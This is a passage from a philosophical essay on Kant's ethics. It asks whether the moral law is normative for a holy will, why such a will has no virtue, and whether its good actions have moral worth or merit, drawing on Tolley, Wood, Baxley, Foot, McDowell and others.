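Tolley says the same about one part of the human mind, the lawgiving will (*Wille*), which is directed to nothing beyond the law and is under no necessitation (6:226). The moral law is therefore not a norm even for *our* practical reason, considered by itself. It becomes a norm for us because our minds also contain inclination and other forces that may pull against reason.

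The paper is mainly about logic, where its thesis is similar. A handbook based on Kant's lectures describes logic as the study of how we ought to think (9:14), and most interpreters have taken this to mean that logical laws are norms for thought. Tolley answers that for Kant there is no such thing as illogical thinking. Whatever conflicts with the principle of contradiction is "not even a thought" (8:195), just as a false friend is not a friend. The human understanding, taken by itself, resembles a holy will in that neither can depart from its own laws. Logical laws become norms only in relation to purposes for which human beings need to think, such as acquiring scientific truth.

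### Normative but not obligatory

The Kant scholar Allen Wood takes the contrary view in *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999). In the passage Tolley quotes, Wood holds that the laws of every will must be normative, so those of a holy will are normative too, "but they are not obligatory". Tolley thinks this only asserts the opposite of what Kant says, and doubts that a law could be normative without being obligatory in any way.

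The complaint has some force. If "normative" meant only "valid", Wood would be claiming only that the moral law applies to a holy will, which nobody in this dispute denies. To disagree with Tolley in substance, Wood needs to say what the law does for an agent it does not oblige.

Bojanowski holds that morally perfect beings know the moral law as normative without experiencing it as obligatory. He rejects what he describes as a frequent claim, that the law is merely descriptive for such beings. His account of human wrongdoing helps explain the difference between knowing the law as normative and experiencing it as obligatory. When we act against the law, we are still conscious of violating it, and this consciousness has both cognitive and emotive content. The cognitive content is our recognition that what we are doing lacks practical universality. The emotive content is what Bojanowski calls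 a humiliating pain.

The cognitive part seems possible without the pain. A holy being never violates the law and so has nothing to be humiliated by, but it could still recognise that a maxim of keeping unrecorded deposits cannot be a universal law. It would then know the law as a standard that separates good maxims from bad ones, whereas a stone has no knowledge of the geological laws it follows.

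This does not yet refute Tolley, who could accept that a holy being knows all about good and bad maxims and still deny that the law is a norm *for it*. On Tolley's definition, a law is a norm for an agent only if the agent can break it.

### Must an agent be able to break a principle?

Other philosophers have defended a requirement of this kind. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), Korsgaard (2008) writes that imperatives are for beings who may follow them or not, and that a rational being must be able to "disobey, resist, or fail to follow" a principle. Kant agrees about imperatives, but Tolley's conclusion depends on extending the claim to all principles, which Kant does not do.

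Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, criticises the requirement after separating three versions of it. Fix, in *The Error Condition* (2019), sets them out as follows:

- On the *logical* version, a principle applies to an agent only if some kind of action would count as violating it, whether or not she could ever perform that action.
- On the *weak imperatival* version, she must also be able to do such an action, and it does not matter why she does it.
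- On the *strong imperatival* version, she must be able to do it through a genuinely practical error, and not merely because of some defect in her theoretical reasoning.

The woman in debt meets all of these conditions. An executor who can go wrong only by misreading the accounts meets the weak version but not the strong one. The executor with the bad theory of ownership is harder to place, because it is unclear whether her mistake is theoretical or practical. A holy being meets only the logical version, because keeping the deposit would violate the law even though a holy being could never do it.

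If being subject to a principle requires only the logical version, then a holy will can be fully subject to the moral law. Lavin argues against the strong version, partly because it rules out perfect rationality, meaning rationality that leads only to correct action. He also argues that it conflicts with constitutivism, the view that the nature of agency determines the standards for action. On this view, part of being able to act is being able to follow certain principles. If being able to violate them were also part of it, an agent would be no more committed to following them than to violating them.

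Fix develops this into a regress. If you had two separate capacities, one for complying with principles and one for deviating from them, you could ask which to exercise. Any answer would be another principle, and you could ask whether to comply with that one or deviate from it. You would never reach a final answer, so nothing would be a norm for you.

Bresolin attributes the automaton objection to Lavin, but the objection relies on something close to the requirement that Lavin's paper attacks. It is therefore more likely to be a thought that Lavin wants to explain and resist than Lavin's own conclusion. Lavin does concede that every kind of practical thought has its own characteristic defect, so there must be such a thing as getting it wrong, but it does not follow that every individual thinker must be able to get it wrong.

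Fix thinks that Lavin's criticism, if sound, also defeats the weak version. He thinks the problem comes from assuming that making an error is a further thing one can *do*. The capacity I am exercising determines what counts as correct. Given 36 and 18, the correct answer is 54 if I am adding them and 2 if I am dividing the first by the second. If I get the answer wrong, I am exercising that capacity imperfectly, not using a separate capacity for mistakes. Fix still believes that there can be norms for human action only if error is possible. But he attributes capacities only to organisms, so his account does not directly cover God or an AI.

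The requirement may also have a more limited purpose. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Michigan, defends it as a constraint on moral theories but denies that considerations about rules can justify it. The dissertation instead appeals to what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. On this account, the possibility of failure would matter when we hold people to a standard and blame them for falling short. We could never have reason to resent a holy being for keeping our money, but the law against keeping it could still be a standard for that being.

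### Rules that constitute and rules that guide

Tolley also gives an argument that does not depend only on the ability to fail. The moral law is *constitutive* of a purely rational being because it specifies what such a being is. Tolley holds that a law cannot be both constitutive of something and normative for it.

Korsgaard thinks that conformity to the categorical imperative is constitutive of action, and that this is why we must regard ourselves as bound by it. Pauer-Studer (2017) explains in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that Korsgaard compares action to a house. A house needs walls and a roof to be a house at all because its purpose is to give shelter, and one house is better than another if it serves that purpose better. Bad action is defective but still action, just as a shabby house is still a house.

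Pauer-Studer objects that some wicked people plan carefully and pursue their ends wholeheartedly, and that it is hard to see how they are defective *as agents*. She proposes instead that the categorical imperative is constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency as such. Someone can break the practice's rules on a particular occasion and remain a moral agent, but someone who rejects the practice outright risks losing that status.

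A rule can both make up an activity and guide the people doing it, as the rules of chess do. Pauer-Studer says that if I move a pawn incorrectly, my opponent corrects me and we carry on. If I keep doing it, my opponent may conclude that I have stopped playing chess.

Tolley could point out that chess players can make illegal moves, whereas a holy will cannot make an immoral one. But two players might never make an illegal move for different reasons. One is a program whose interface rejects any illegal move it tries, and the other is a master who knows the game so well that illegal moves never occur to her. The rules describe both players' moves equally well, but only the master moves her bishop diagonally *because* that is how bishops move. She might slip one day, but that possibility does not explain how the rules guide her today. If she understood the game so perfectly that she could not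 slip, the rules would presumably still guide her.

### Which view fits Kant's text

Kant does not use the word "normative" in the argument at 4:412–414, so the passage cannot settle what the word should mean. If a norm is by definition something its subjects can break, Tolley is right that the moral law is not a norm for a holy will. That would be a fairly small result, since it follows almost immediately from step 2 of Kant's argument. The larger claim, that the law *only* describes such a will, fits the text less well.

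Kant says that a perfectly good will would stand "just as much under objective laws" as ours does. This translation is by Wood, Tolley's opponent here, but the point does not depend on his wording, since Thomas Abbott's much older version, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, has "equally subject to objective laws". A falling stone is also subject to laws, so the phrase alone does not settle the dispute. But Kant adds that these are laws *of the good*, and that the representation of the good determines the will. In a holy being, the law works through the agent's grasp of it, as the rules of chess do in a master.

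Kant's definition of the impermissible at 4:439 also suggests that the moral law does more than describe how a holy being acts. The definition allows us to say that some actions are wrong for such a being, which a mere description would not. If a planet left its predicted orbit, astronomers would correct the prediction rather than blame the planet.

Tolley's use of 6:226 also has a problem. Tolley connects free choice (*Willkür*) with the interaction between reason and sensible impulses, and so regards a holy will as practical reason alone. But Kant says at 5:32 that the *Willkür* of a holy will is incapable of a conflicting maxim. On this account, God has a power of choice as well as the reason that gives the law, so what Kant says about *Wille* by itself need not be true of a holy will as a whole.

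The lecture notes are Tolley's best evidence. If God determines himself by the law, and this means by himself, then the law is not something separate that God could compare himself with. But the notes deny only that necessitation and the "ought" apply to God, which Wood and Bojanowski also deny. The law can be God's own reason and still make God's volition good.

Of the three views, Bojanowski's seems closest to Kant's, as long as knowing the law "as normative" does not include the thought that one might fall short of it. That thought would be false of a holy being, but such a being can still know that keeping the deposit would be wrong and return the money for that reason.

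## Why a holy will has no virtue

Kant thinks that a holy being has no virtue, because by "virtue" he means the strength to overcome something in oneself, and a holy being has nothing in itself to overcome. This applies even to honesty, which most of us would call a virtue and which a holy being seems to have perfectly, since it would never steal money left with it for safekeeping.

In the introduction to *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, which Thomas Abbott translated in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*, Kant defines fortitude as the power and resolve to resist a strong but unjust opponent. Virtue is fortitude against an opponent within ourselves (6:380). He later defines virtue as "the strength of the man's maxim in his obedience to duty" (6:394). He adds that we know strength of any kind only by the obstacles it can overcome. For virtue, these obstacles are natural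 inclinations that may conflict with a person's moral purpose.

Kant holds that virtue requires the idea of duty to restrain inclination (6:394). If a man wants to keep a deposit but returns it because he is more afraid of gossip, one inclination has merely restrained another. A habit of returning deposits is not enough either. Kant compares a habit that does not come from firm principles to a mechanism, which offers no security against new temptations (6:383–384).

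In the second *Critique*, Kant called virtue "moral disposition in conflict" and contrasted it with holiness, which would be complete purity of will (5:84). He had long held this view. Baxley's *Virtue, self-mastery, and the autocracy of practical reason* quotes notes on Kant's lectures from the early 1760s, in which he grants God and the angels holiness "but not virtue" (27:13), because virtue involves an inner struggle.

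This does not make a holy being deficient. Kant at one point puts virtue, lack of virtue and vice on a scale as +a, 0 and −a, where 0 means moral weakness (6:384). A holy being has no virtue, but it would be absurd to place it at 0 with people who mean well and keep giving in to temptation, because the scale makes sense only for agents with something to overcome.

### Giving the law and carrying it out

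Kant says finite holy beings would have no doctrine of virtue, because such a doctrine concerns the autocracy of practical reason (its power over opposing inclinations) as well as its autonomy (6:383). We do not perceive this power directly but infer it from the categorical imperative. If I ought to return the money however much I want to keep it, I must be able to return it.

A holy being could not make this inference, since it is under no imperative, and it would have no use for the conclusion. It could still study the part of ethics that works out which maxims can be universal laws. But Kant's doctrine of virtue also advises against avarice, envy and drunkenness, and a holy being would not need this advice because it is not tempted by these vices.

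Kant took the word "autocracy" from politics. In lectures of 1784–85, he said that when the moral law moves the will, reason has both legislative and executive power (29:626). As Baxley explains, autonomy is the legislative power, which we all have, and autocracy is the executive power, which human beings must acquire through self-discipline. The woman in debt knows by her own reason that she may not keep the deposit, and she would know this even if she spent the money. To hand it over, she also needs autocracy, the ability to act on what she knows while her creditors are at the door. Baxley notes that for Kant this ability includes controlling one's imagination and suspending judgment (27:364–368), so it would help the woman avoid planning what she could buy.

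For Kant, a holy being carries out the law without fail but lacks autocracy, or executive power, because it has no hindrances to overcome. Similarly, in a country where everyone gladly keeps the law, the law is fully in effect but the police have nothing to do. Bacin (2021), in *The Fate of Autonomy in Kant's Metaphysics of Morals*, argues that autocracy is a further layer of autonomy rather than a supplement to it, because in autocracy reason's law takes effect in the maxims of an individual agent. If autocracy were only this, a holy being would have it in the highest degree. But Bacin also connects autocracy with the hindrances that finite agents face, and Kant needs this element for his contrast at 6:383.

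### Strength without obstacles

A later passage (6:405) complicates this account. Kant writes that virtue signifies moral strength of will, but that this definition is incomplete because such strength "might also belong to a holy (superhuman) being". Such a being has no impulses that oppose the law, and it willingly does everything the law requires. Kant therefore defines virtue more narrowly as the moral strength of a *human* will in obeying duty.

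So a holy will might be strong without being virtuous. Even if we know strength only by the obstacles it can overcome, those obstacles may be evidence of strength rather than its source. A bridge that has carried only bicycles may be strong enough for lorries. Engineers can find out by loading it, but the load does not make it strong. Kant draws a similar distinction at 6:397, where he warns against confusing the conditions under which *we* estimate a magnitude with the conditions of the magnitude itself.

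The bridge's strength consists in what it would carry if someone drove a lorry across, but we cannot explain a holy being's strength by how great a temptation it would withstand, because nothing could tempt it. Its strength would have to be something else, perhaps that its grasp of the good is enough by itself to determine what it does. Kant does not say this, and his "might" suggests that he did not want to commit himself. He also says that human beings have to *acquire* moral strength, by contemplating the dignity of the law and by exercise (6:397), which a holy being would not have to do.

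Whatever this strength is, Kant's concession at 6:405 affects what it means to lack virtue. If he had equated virtue with moral strength, a being without virtue would be weak. On his narrower definition, a holy being has no virtue because of its situation, and it may lack nothing good.

### Haller's angels

Still, Kant was drawn to the thought that people who struggle and win are better than beings that never had to. He says virtue shines so brightly as an ideal that, to human eyes, it seems to put holiness itself in the shade (6:396–397). In a footnote he adapts two lines by the Swiss anatomist and poet Albrecht von Haller, which read in Abbott's translation: "With all his failings, man is still / Better than angels void of will."

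In his poem on the origin of evil, Haller writes that God loves no compulsion and that the world with its defects is better than a realm of angels without wills. These lines help to explain why God would create people who can sin. Haller was comparing worlds, whereas Kant's adaptation ranks human beings above angels.

In the main text he immediately rejects this ranking, calling virtue's apparent superiority an illusion. We can measure strength only by the obstacles it could overcome, so we mistake a feature of how we measure it for a feature of the strength itself (6:397). An audience may make the same mistake when it claps harder for a pianist who visibly struggles through a difficult sonata than for one who finds it easy. The struggle may show more courage, but it does not make the performance better.

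Kant quotes Haller again in the *Religion* and gives a similar explanation (6:65n). He says that human reason cannot conceive of considerable moral worth in a person's actions without picturing that person in human form, but adds that he is not claiming the worth itself depends on this. For the same reason, the Bible describes God's love as a sacrifice, although we cannot understand how a being that needs nothing could give anything up. Kant accepts such analogies as aids to understanding but rejects any inference from them to the object itself. Even if we can understand the cause of a plant only by comparing that cause to a craftsman, it does not follow that the cause is intelligent.

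Kant's account of our duties also counts against ranking virtue above holiness. Kant treats the pursuit of holiness as a strict duty, though human frailty leaves some latitude in how far we get (6:446–447), as Aksoy (2024) explains in *Kant on Moral Autocracy, Moral Faith and Happiness*. If virtue were better than holiness, we would have a duty to strive for something worse than the virtue we can already achieve.

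Haller's angels are also poor representatives of holiness, because they have no wills. Such an angel would do right as a clock keeps time, and Kant could readily agree that a flawed human being is better than that kind of angel. But he doesn't rely on the angels' lack of will. In the *Religion* he describes the inhabitants of heaven as safe from going astray because of "the holiness of their nature".

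Obstacles do matter to Kant when we need an example to follow. He says that if we were given someone whose will could not go wrong as an example, we would reply that we too would resist every temptation if we had such a will (6:64).

### The Aristotelian objection

A critic may accept all this about angels and still think that Kant has the wrong idea of human virtue. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the self-controlled person, who has strong bad appetites but does not follow them, from the temperate person, who does not have them. The temperate person is the better of the two, and only she has the virtue of temperance. By this standard, Kant seems to have mistaken self-control for virtue.

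Suppose two executors each return a deposit. One lies awake for a week thinking about what she could do with the money, while the other never considers keeping it. Most of us would prefer the second as an executor and probably also as a friend, partly because she is the safer choice and partly because the first seems not to care quite enough about what belongs to the heirs. Baxley lists Julia Annas, Rosalind Hursthouse and Martha Nussbaum among the philosophers who have questioned whether Kant can tell someone who merely acts rightly from someone who is wholehearted about it.

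Aristotle and Kant agree about the gods. Aristotle says that a god's state is higher than virtue, and in the tenth book of the Nicomachean Ethics he finds it absurd to imagine gods making contracts and returning deposits, or to praise them for having no bad appetites. The dispute is about human beings, and part of it is verbal. Abbott observes in a note to his translation that some moralists use "virtue" for the efforts of imperfect beings, while others use it for excellence in Aristotle's sense. But even if Kant and Aristotle agreed on the meaning of the word, they could still disagree about which executor is better.

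John McDowell gives a modern account of the difference between self-control and virtue in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). The self-controlled person weighs the attractions of keeping a deposit against the claims of honesty, and decides to be honest. In the virtuous person, her view of what the situation requires *silences* the attractions, so that they do not count as reasons at all. She still likes money and would be delighted to inherit some, but she doesn't regard the fact that the deposit would pay her debts as a reason to keep it. The account is persuasive for deposits, but it is harder to accept when doing right would mean losing one's life, because it does not seem a failing to see that as a reason against doing it, even if an insufficient one.

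In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Philippa Foot is closer to Kant in describing the virtues as corrective. She says each virtue concerns a point at which human beings are prone to temptation or short of motivation. But she denies that every difficulty adds to virtue. Poverty makes honesty harder, so a poor person who does not steal shows more virtue than a rich one. Being tempted to steal, by contrast, shows that a person is not wholly honest. Foot applies this distinction to Kant's grieving benefactor, who helps others although sorrow has extinguished his sympathy (4:398). His grief happened to him, and he needs more virtue to act well despite it. If he were cold by temperament, his difficulty in helping others would be a defect in his charity.

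Foot's distinction explains our divided response to the woman in debt. We admire her for returning the money when she is so short of it, and we would admire her no less if she had not wanted to keep it. In practice the two difficulties are hard to separate, because her debts make the money so attractive. But she is responsible for what she attends to, and another woman with the same debts might have thought about the heirs.

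### Schiller's beautiful soul

Kant's contemporary Friedrich Schiller raised a similar objection in *On Grace and Dignity*, though he accepted the main principles of Kant's ethics. According to Baxley, Schiller complained that Kant makes inclination look like "a very suspicious companion" in moral life.

Schiller's ideal is the beautiful soul, a person who has brought her inclinations into harmony with reason. She can trust her instincts with some security and need not consult reason before each action. She enjoys doing what is right and does not experience the moral law as a command. If a human being could be like this, she would come close to holiness as Kant describes it at 5:83–84, where a creature likes obeying every moral law.

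Kant replies to Schiller in a long note to the *Religion* (6:23n). He praises Schiller's treatise as masterly and says they agree on the most important principles. But he will not associate grace with the *concept* of duty, because duty involves unconditional obligation and its majesty inspires awe, like the law on Sinai. He writes that the Graces keep a respectful distance while duty is in question, and that Hercules becomes the leader of the Muses only after he has slain the monsters.

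Kant then says that virtue has a cheerful temperament. He thinks a dejected, slavish spirit always hides a hatred of the law. Doing her duty gladly is a sign that a person has really made the good her own. So Kant does not want the second executor to worry, and he would find her good cheer encouraging.

Baxley thinks that this reply exaggerates the agreement. Schiller considers pleasure in acting well part of virtue, while Kant thinks the pleasure follows from doing one's duty from duty. Baxley finds the deeper disagreement in notes on Kant's lectures of 1793–94. According to Schiller, the law is an imperative only for people who actually have contrary inclinations. Kant holds that it is an imperative for anyone who *could* act against it, so a beautiful soul with no wish to keep the deposit would still have a duty to return it.

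Kant also thinks that harmonious inclinations are weaker evidence of virtue than Schiller supposes. In the *Religion*, he says that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to root them out would be harmful (6:58). He agrees with the Stoics that virtue is a struggle, but he thinks the struggle is against a propensity in the will itself to put happiness before duty, rather than against the inclinations. That propensity may remain even when the inclinations are calm. A person's desires might therefore agree with her duties because those duties have not yet been demanding.

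### Autocracy and self-control

Baxley uses this material to answer the Aristotelian objection. On her reading, autocracy is more than self-control, because a person who has acquired it holds her tendency to evil in check and so avoids the turmoil of fighting every desire as it comes. Kant rejected the idea, from a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten, that virtue consists in conquering oneself. He told his students that it is far better to govern oneself so well that no victory is needed (27:368–369). Baxley places autocracy between anarchy, in which the inclinations rule, and tyranny, in which reason uses too much force on them.

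Bacin complains that Baxley combines passages from very different periods. The remark about self-conquest comes from Collins's notes, which go back to lectures of the mid-1770s, before Kant worked out his idea of autonomy. The point is fair, but Baxley's reading does not depend on those notes. In 1797 Kant still wrote that "the true strength of virtue is the mind at rest", with a firm and deliberate resolution to put its law into practice (6:409).

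On the same page, Kant says that virtue can never settle and that it inevitably falls if it is not rising. This is compatible with the previous remark if that one is about agitation and this one is about vigilance. A recovering alcoholic may feel calm and not have wanted a drink for twenty years, and still not keep whisky in the house.

The second executor can therefore have virtue in Kant's sense, even though she does not struggle. Kant measures strength by the obstacles it *can* overcome (6:394), and she may be able to overcome more than the executor who lay awake, though we have less evidence of her strength. Bacin even says that the moral law "silences" the hindrances to it, which brings Kant close to McDowell. This fits the condition that successful mastery might produce, but it goes a little too far as a description of autocracy at 6:383, since nobody needs to master an inclination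 that has already been silenced.

Baxley's reply defeats the charge that Kantian virtue is only strained self-control, but it does not show that Kant and Aristotle agree. Aristotle thinks a well-brought-up person can lose her bad appetites, and he calls the result virtue. Kant thinks every human being has a propensity to evil that she can control but never remove. If Kant is right, no one is temperate in Aristotle's sense, and people who seem temperate in that sense either govern themselves well or are lucky.

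### An agent with nothing to master

Kant remarks that many people who have led long and blameless lives may only have been fortunate in escaping temptation (6:392–393). Such people could still be tempted later. The harder case is an agent that has nothing to master and never had. An example is the executor who is by nature incapable of wanting other people's property but whose judgment is fallible.

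Kant's two categories at 6:383 do not fit her. She is not holy, because she can be wrong about what honesty requires. But where property is concerned, she has no inclinations for autocracy to master, so her honesty is not virtue either. The closest parallel is Diogenes' perfect natural man, whom Baxley takes from Kant's lectures. He lives according to reason without struggle, and Kant says that he "has no need of virtue, for he has no concept of evil" (29:603). This describes an innocent person, who was calm from the start, whereas Baxley's autocratic person had to achieve calm.

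Aristotle would not automatically call the executor temperate. His temperate person has appetites, enjoys the right things to the right extent, and became temperate through practice. He regards people who hardly enjoy such things as scarcely human and does not count their condition as a virtue. Schiller's ideal of the beautiful soul also presupposes educated inclinations. An agent with no inclinations would have nothing to bring into harmony with reason, and so could not have a beautiful soul.

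On Foot's account, whether honesty is a virtue in an agent depends largely on what kind of being the agent is. A human executor may be thoroughly honest because theft never occurs to her, provided that this comes from her respect for what belongs to others. She can even face difficulties in acting honestly, such as chaotic records or heirs who are hard to trace. But honesty is a virtue for human beings because they are generally open to temptation about property. A perfectly trained AI does not belong to a kind that is open to such temptation, so it is doubtful that honesty would correct anything in it.

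McDowell's account is the most favorable to an agent without temptations. Silencing requires something to silence, so if money has never mattered to the executor, her view of the situation silences nothing. But for McDowell, virtue is mainly a sensitivity to what a situation requires, which does not depend on a history of temptation. The executor has the essential part of the virtue if she returns the deposit because she sees that it belongs to the heirs, but not if she returns it only because no alternative ever occurs to her.

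## Whether good action without duty has moral worth

A holy being returns a deposit because it sees that the money belongs to the heirs. It cannot act from duty, so by Kant's definitions its action seems to have no moral worth. Yet Kant calls the holy will "absolutely good" (4:439). He also opens the first section of the *Groundwork* by claiming that nothing in the world, or outside it, is good without limitation except a good will (4:393). Presumably he mentions what is outside the world because he has God in mind.

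The *Critique of Practical Reason* makes the conflict worse. Kant imagines that God and eternity stood constantly before our eyes (5:147). We would hardly ever break the law, but most of us would keep it from fear, a few from hope, and nobody from duty. He compares us in that state to puppets that gesture well but have no life in them. Our actions would have no moral worth, and Kant adds that in the eyes of supreme wisdom a person's worth depends only on the moral worth of their actions. He is writing about human beings, and he cannot have meant the remark to hold for every rational being, because then God would have no worth.

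Robert Stern, who explains obligation as felt necessity, replies that duty displays a good will only under human "limitations and hindrances" (4:397). Without them there would be no duty, but the will could be just as good. Kant adds that the hindrances make a good will shine "all the more brightly" by contrast, but this makes its goodness easier to see without increasing it.

Wood, in *The Good Will*, also argues that good willing must be wider than acting from duty, since God's will is good and never acts from duty. He thinks this is true of human beings too. In his view, acting from duty means actually constraining oneself. A merchant with a good will who has no wish to cheat has nothing to restrain, so he does not act from duty when he charges a fair price. His action lacks moral worth in Kant's sense, but there is nothing wrong with him. Wood suggests that Kant starts with cases of struggle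 because he expects his readers to esteem a good will more in those cases.

This makes God's case look less peculiar, but it conflicts with a common defence of Kant, on which a person acts from duty if she would have done the same without any helpful inclination. Wood objects that Kant never asks what the merchant would have done in other circumstances. Kant does not ask this in the example, but he comes close in the preface, where he complains that a motive other than the law will sometimes produce actions *contrary* to it (4:390). The wider point does not depend on this dispute. In *The Relation of Moral Worth to the Good Will in Kant's Ethics*, Schaller (1992) argues that only people with a good will can act from duty, but that a good will does not consist in acting from duty.

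Stern's reply explains how a holy *will* can be good, but not whether a holy being's *action* has moral worth or whether the being deserves any credit for it.

### Four kinds of value

The puzzle conflates goodness of will, moral worth, merit and dignity, which are properties of different things. An agent can have one without another.

Kant says that a will is absolutely good if it "cannot be evil" (4:437), so the inability to go wrong is part of what makes a holy will so good. A human will can also be good if it puts the moral law above everything else, but it could still become evil. In both cases, the goodness belongs to the will itself and doesn't depend on success. If a holy being sends money and the ship carrying it sinks, the being's will is as good as before.

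An action has moral worth because of its motive. In *Kant on Moral Worth*, Simmons (1989) distinguishes the moral worth of actions from that of persons. The distinction matters because a good person does many things that have no moral worth, such as eating breakfast, and we don't think less of her for doing them.

According to Kant, something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, while something with dignity has no equivalent (4:434). Bookkeeping skill has a market price, since a firm could hire another bookkeeper. Morality has dignity, and so does humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality" (4:435).

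A reviewer of Stern's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how all human beings can have absolute worth if only a good will has it. The words "capable of" suggest that dignity belongs to the capacity for morality, while goodness of will depends on how someone uses that capacity. A man who keeps the deposit has a bad will, but he still has dignity, and the heirs may not treat him as a mere means of getting their money back. Kant isn't entirely consistent about this, because he also speaks of the dignity of a person who fulfils all her duties (4:440). But he says in the same place that her sublimity comes from giving the law, not from being subject to it. A holy being also gives itself the law, so it loses no dignity by having no duties.

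### Merit and obstacles

Merit is the credit an agent deserves for an action. In the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant says that an action is meritorious if the agent does more, in the way of duty, than the law can compel him to do. If he does exactly what the law requires, he has only done what he owes (6:227). By this standard, nobody earns merit by returning a deposit to the owner's heirs, since they could have demanded it.

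*The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* allows the woman in debt some merit after all. The heirs can demand that she hand over the money, but not that she do so out of respect for their right to it. Kant therefore says that acting rightly towards others is not meritorious in itself, but acting out of respect for their rights is (6:390–391).

He also gives a rule for how much merit a good action has (6:228). Merit is greater when the agent had to overcome greater natural obstacles, which come from sensibility, and smaller when the ground of duty is stronger. His example is rescuing a complete stranger from great distress at considerable personal sacrifice. Blame follows the reverse rule, so a wrong action is more culpable if the natural obstacle to doing right was small and the duty was strong. The woman in debt therefore deserves more credit for returning the deposit than a millionaire would,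 and the millionaire would deserve more blame for keeping it.

Kant allows degrees of responsibility even though he holds that a person is either free or not. Blöser (2015), in *Degrees of Responsibility in Kant's Practical Philosophy*, reconciles these claims by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. Being an accountable person is all or nothing, but praise or blame for a particular action can be a matter of degree. The distinction also allows the holy being to be fully accountable for returning the deposit even though it overcame no obstacle.

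It is better to say that merit does not apply to a holy being than that it has very little merit or a great deal. One could argue that it has more merit than anyone else because it owes nothing, so every good thing it does is more than the law can compel. But this treats the holy being like an employee who stays late to help a colleague. She can do more than her contract requires only because she has a contract. "More than she owes" has no clear meaning for an agent to which owing does not apply.

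Kant sometimes writes as if difficulty itself made an action good. Near the end of the second *Critique*, he imagines telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people press to help them slander an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn (5:155–156). The man refuses their offers of gifts and high rank. He still refuses when they threaten him with the loss of his friends, his freedom and his life, and when his family begs him to give in. The boy's approval grows into admiration and then amazement, and Kant writes that virtue here is "worth so much only because it costs so much".

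But he adds that our admiration rests entirely on the purity of the man's principle. The man's sacrifice matters because it removes every motive connected with happiness, which lets us see how pure his principle is. As with moral strength, the obstacle is evidence of the value but doesn't create it.

The woman in debt and the holy being can now be compared on all four values:

| Kind of value | What has it | Tempted woman who returns the deposit | Holy being that returns it |
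|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness of will | A will | Good if she puts the law first, but able to become evil | Absolutely good, because it cannot be evil |
| Moral worth | An action | Yes, because she acts from duty | None by Kant's definition, but open to argument |
| Merit | An agent, for an action | Some, and more if her temptation is stronger | Does not apply |
| Dignity | A being capable of morality | Yes | Yes |

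All four presuppose a will, or at least the capacity for one, so an AI belongs in the table only if it has one.

### Does moral worth extend to a holy will?

One way to give the holy being's action moral worth is to treat acting from duty as the finite form of something more general, which is acting from recognition of the law. The argument for this uses Kant's own account of why duty matters:

1. The special goodness that we call moral consists in the representation of the law itself determining the will (4:401).
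2. In a being with inclinations, this produces respect for the law, and the being acts under constraint. That is acting from duty.
3. In a holy being, the representation of the good also determines the will (4:414), but without respect or constraint.
4. So what makes action from duty morally good is also present when a holy being acts.

Kant supports the second step in a footnote, where he says that respect is the *effect* of the law on the subject, not the cause of the law (4:401n). Kahn similarly argues in *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth* that action from duty has special moral worth because it is an instance of good willing, and the good will is the only unconditional good. A holy being's action is also an instance of good willing, so the same explanation should cover it. There is also some evidence in Collins's notes on Kant's lectures, from which Bresolin quotes the remark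 that holy dispositions "are morally good, but not those of man" (27:263).

Wood would object to the fourth step. If acting from duty is acting with self-constraint, then constraint may be part of what gives the action its worth, and the holy being lacks it. Constraint alone isn't enough, since a miser who longs for wine but makes himself drink water so that he can grow richer shows plenty of self-constraint, and his action has no moral worth. But this doesn't show that constraint is unnecessary.

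Kant denies moral worth to the kindly man because the man's motive agrees with duty only by luck (4:398). This reason does not apply to the holy being, whose grasp of the good guarantees that it acts well.

Alternatively, one could say that moral worth applies only to finite beings that can be tempted. On this view, the holy being's action is good, but asking about its moral worth is like asking whether someone whom nothing can hurt is brave. *About the Groundwork* helpfully distinguishes between an action's being morally admirable and its having "moral worth" in Kant's technical sense. This view is compatible with all of Kant's definitions. It does require reading the remark at 5:147, that a person's worth depends entirely on moral worth, as a remark about human beings, but the context easily allows that reading.

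She still needs to explain what is good about the holy being's *action*, as distinct from its will. Kant says that keeping promises and being benevolent from principle have "inner worth" (4:435), which lies in the maxims and not in the results. A holy being that keeps its promise to a dead man seems to meet this description. But if she accepts this answer, she grants that the action has moral value because of the principle behind it, and refuses only to call that value "moral worth".

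So the two proposals are fairly close. Restricting moral worth to finite beings fits Kant's definitions better, but extending it beyond them fits his reasons better. The proposals differ more over people who do right without a struggle, such as the executor who never considers keeping the deposit. If moral worth comes from recognising the law, her action can have it as long as the heirs' right is what moves her, but it has none if moral worth requires actual constraint.

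Guyer (2012), in *Moral Worth, Virtue, and Merit*, gives some support to the more generous answer. Many readers ask whether an action from duty can keep its moral worth if a friendly inclination also helps to produce it. Guyer argues that Kant's account of free action has no room for inclinations that merely help, because an inclination can move a person only if her freely chosen fundamental maxim lets it. If that is right, the executor's good cheer is not a rival explanation of what she does. To judge the worth of her action, we have to look at her fundamental maxim, which may be the same as that of the woman who struggles.

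The extension seems preferable for this reason, although it goes beyond what Kant wrote. It makes moral worth depend on why an agent acts and counts the amount of struggle only toward merit.

### Praise for an agent that could not do otherwise

Even if the holy being's action has moral worth, praising it may seem out of place, because we do not usually praise something for doing what it could not avoid, and the holy being could not have kept the money.

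Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argues that the ability to do otherwise matters for blame but not for praise. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free and responsible even if her action was determined, while someone who does the wrong thing is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. We often talk as if this were so. "He couldn't hurt a fly" is a compliment, and when a friend says she couldn't resist buying you a present, you think of how fond of you she is. But a kleptomaniac who cannot resist taking your watch has an excuse.

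Wolf derives both halves of this view from one condition. She proposes that a responsible agent could have done otherwise *if there had been good and sufficient reason to*. The woman in debt who returns the deposit has no such reason to keep it, so the condition does not require that she could actually have kept it. Somebody who keeps a deposit does have such reason to return it, so he meets the condition only if he really could have returned it.

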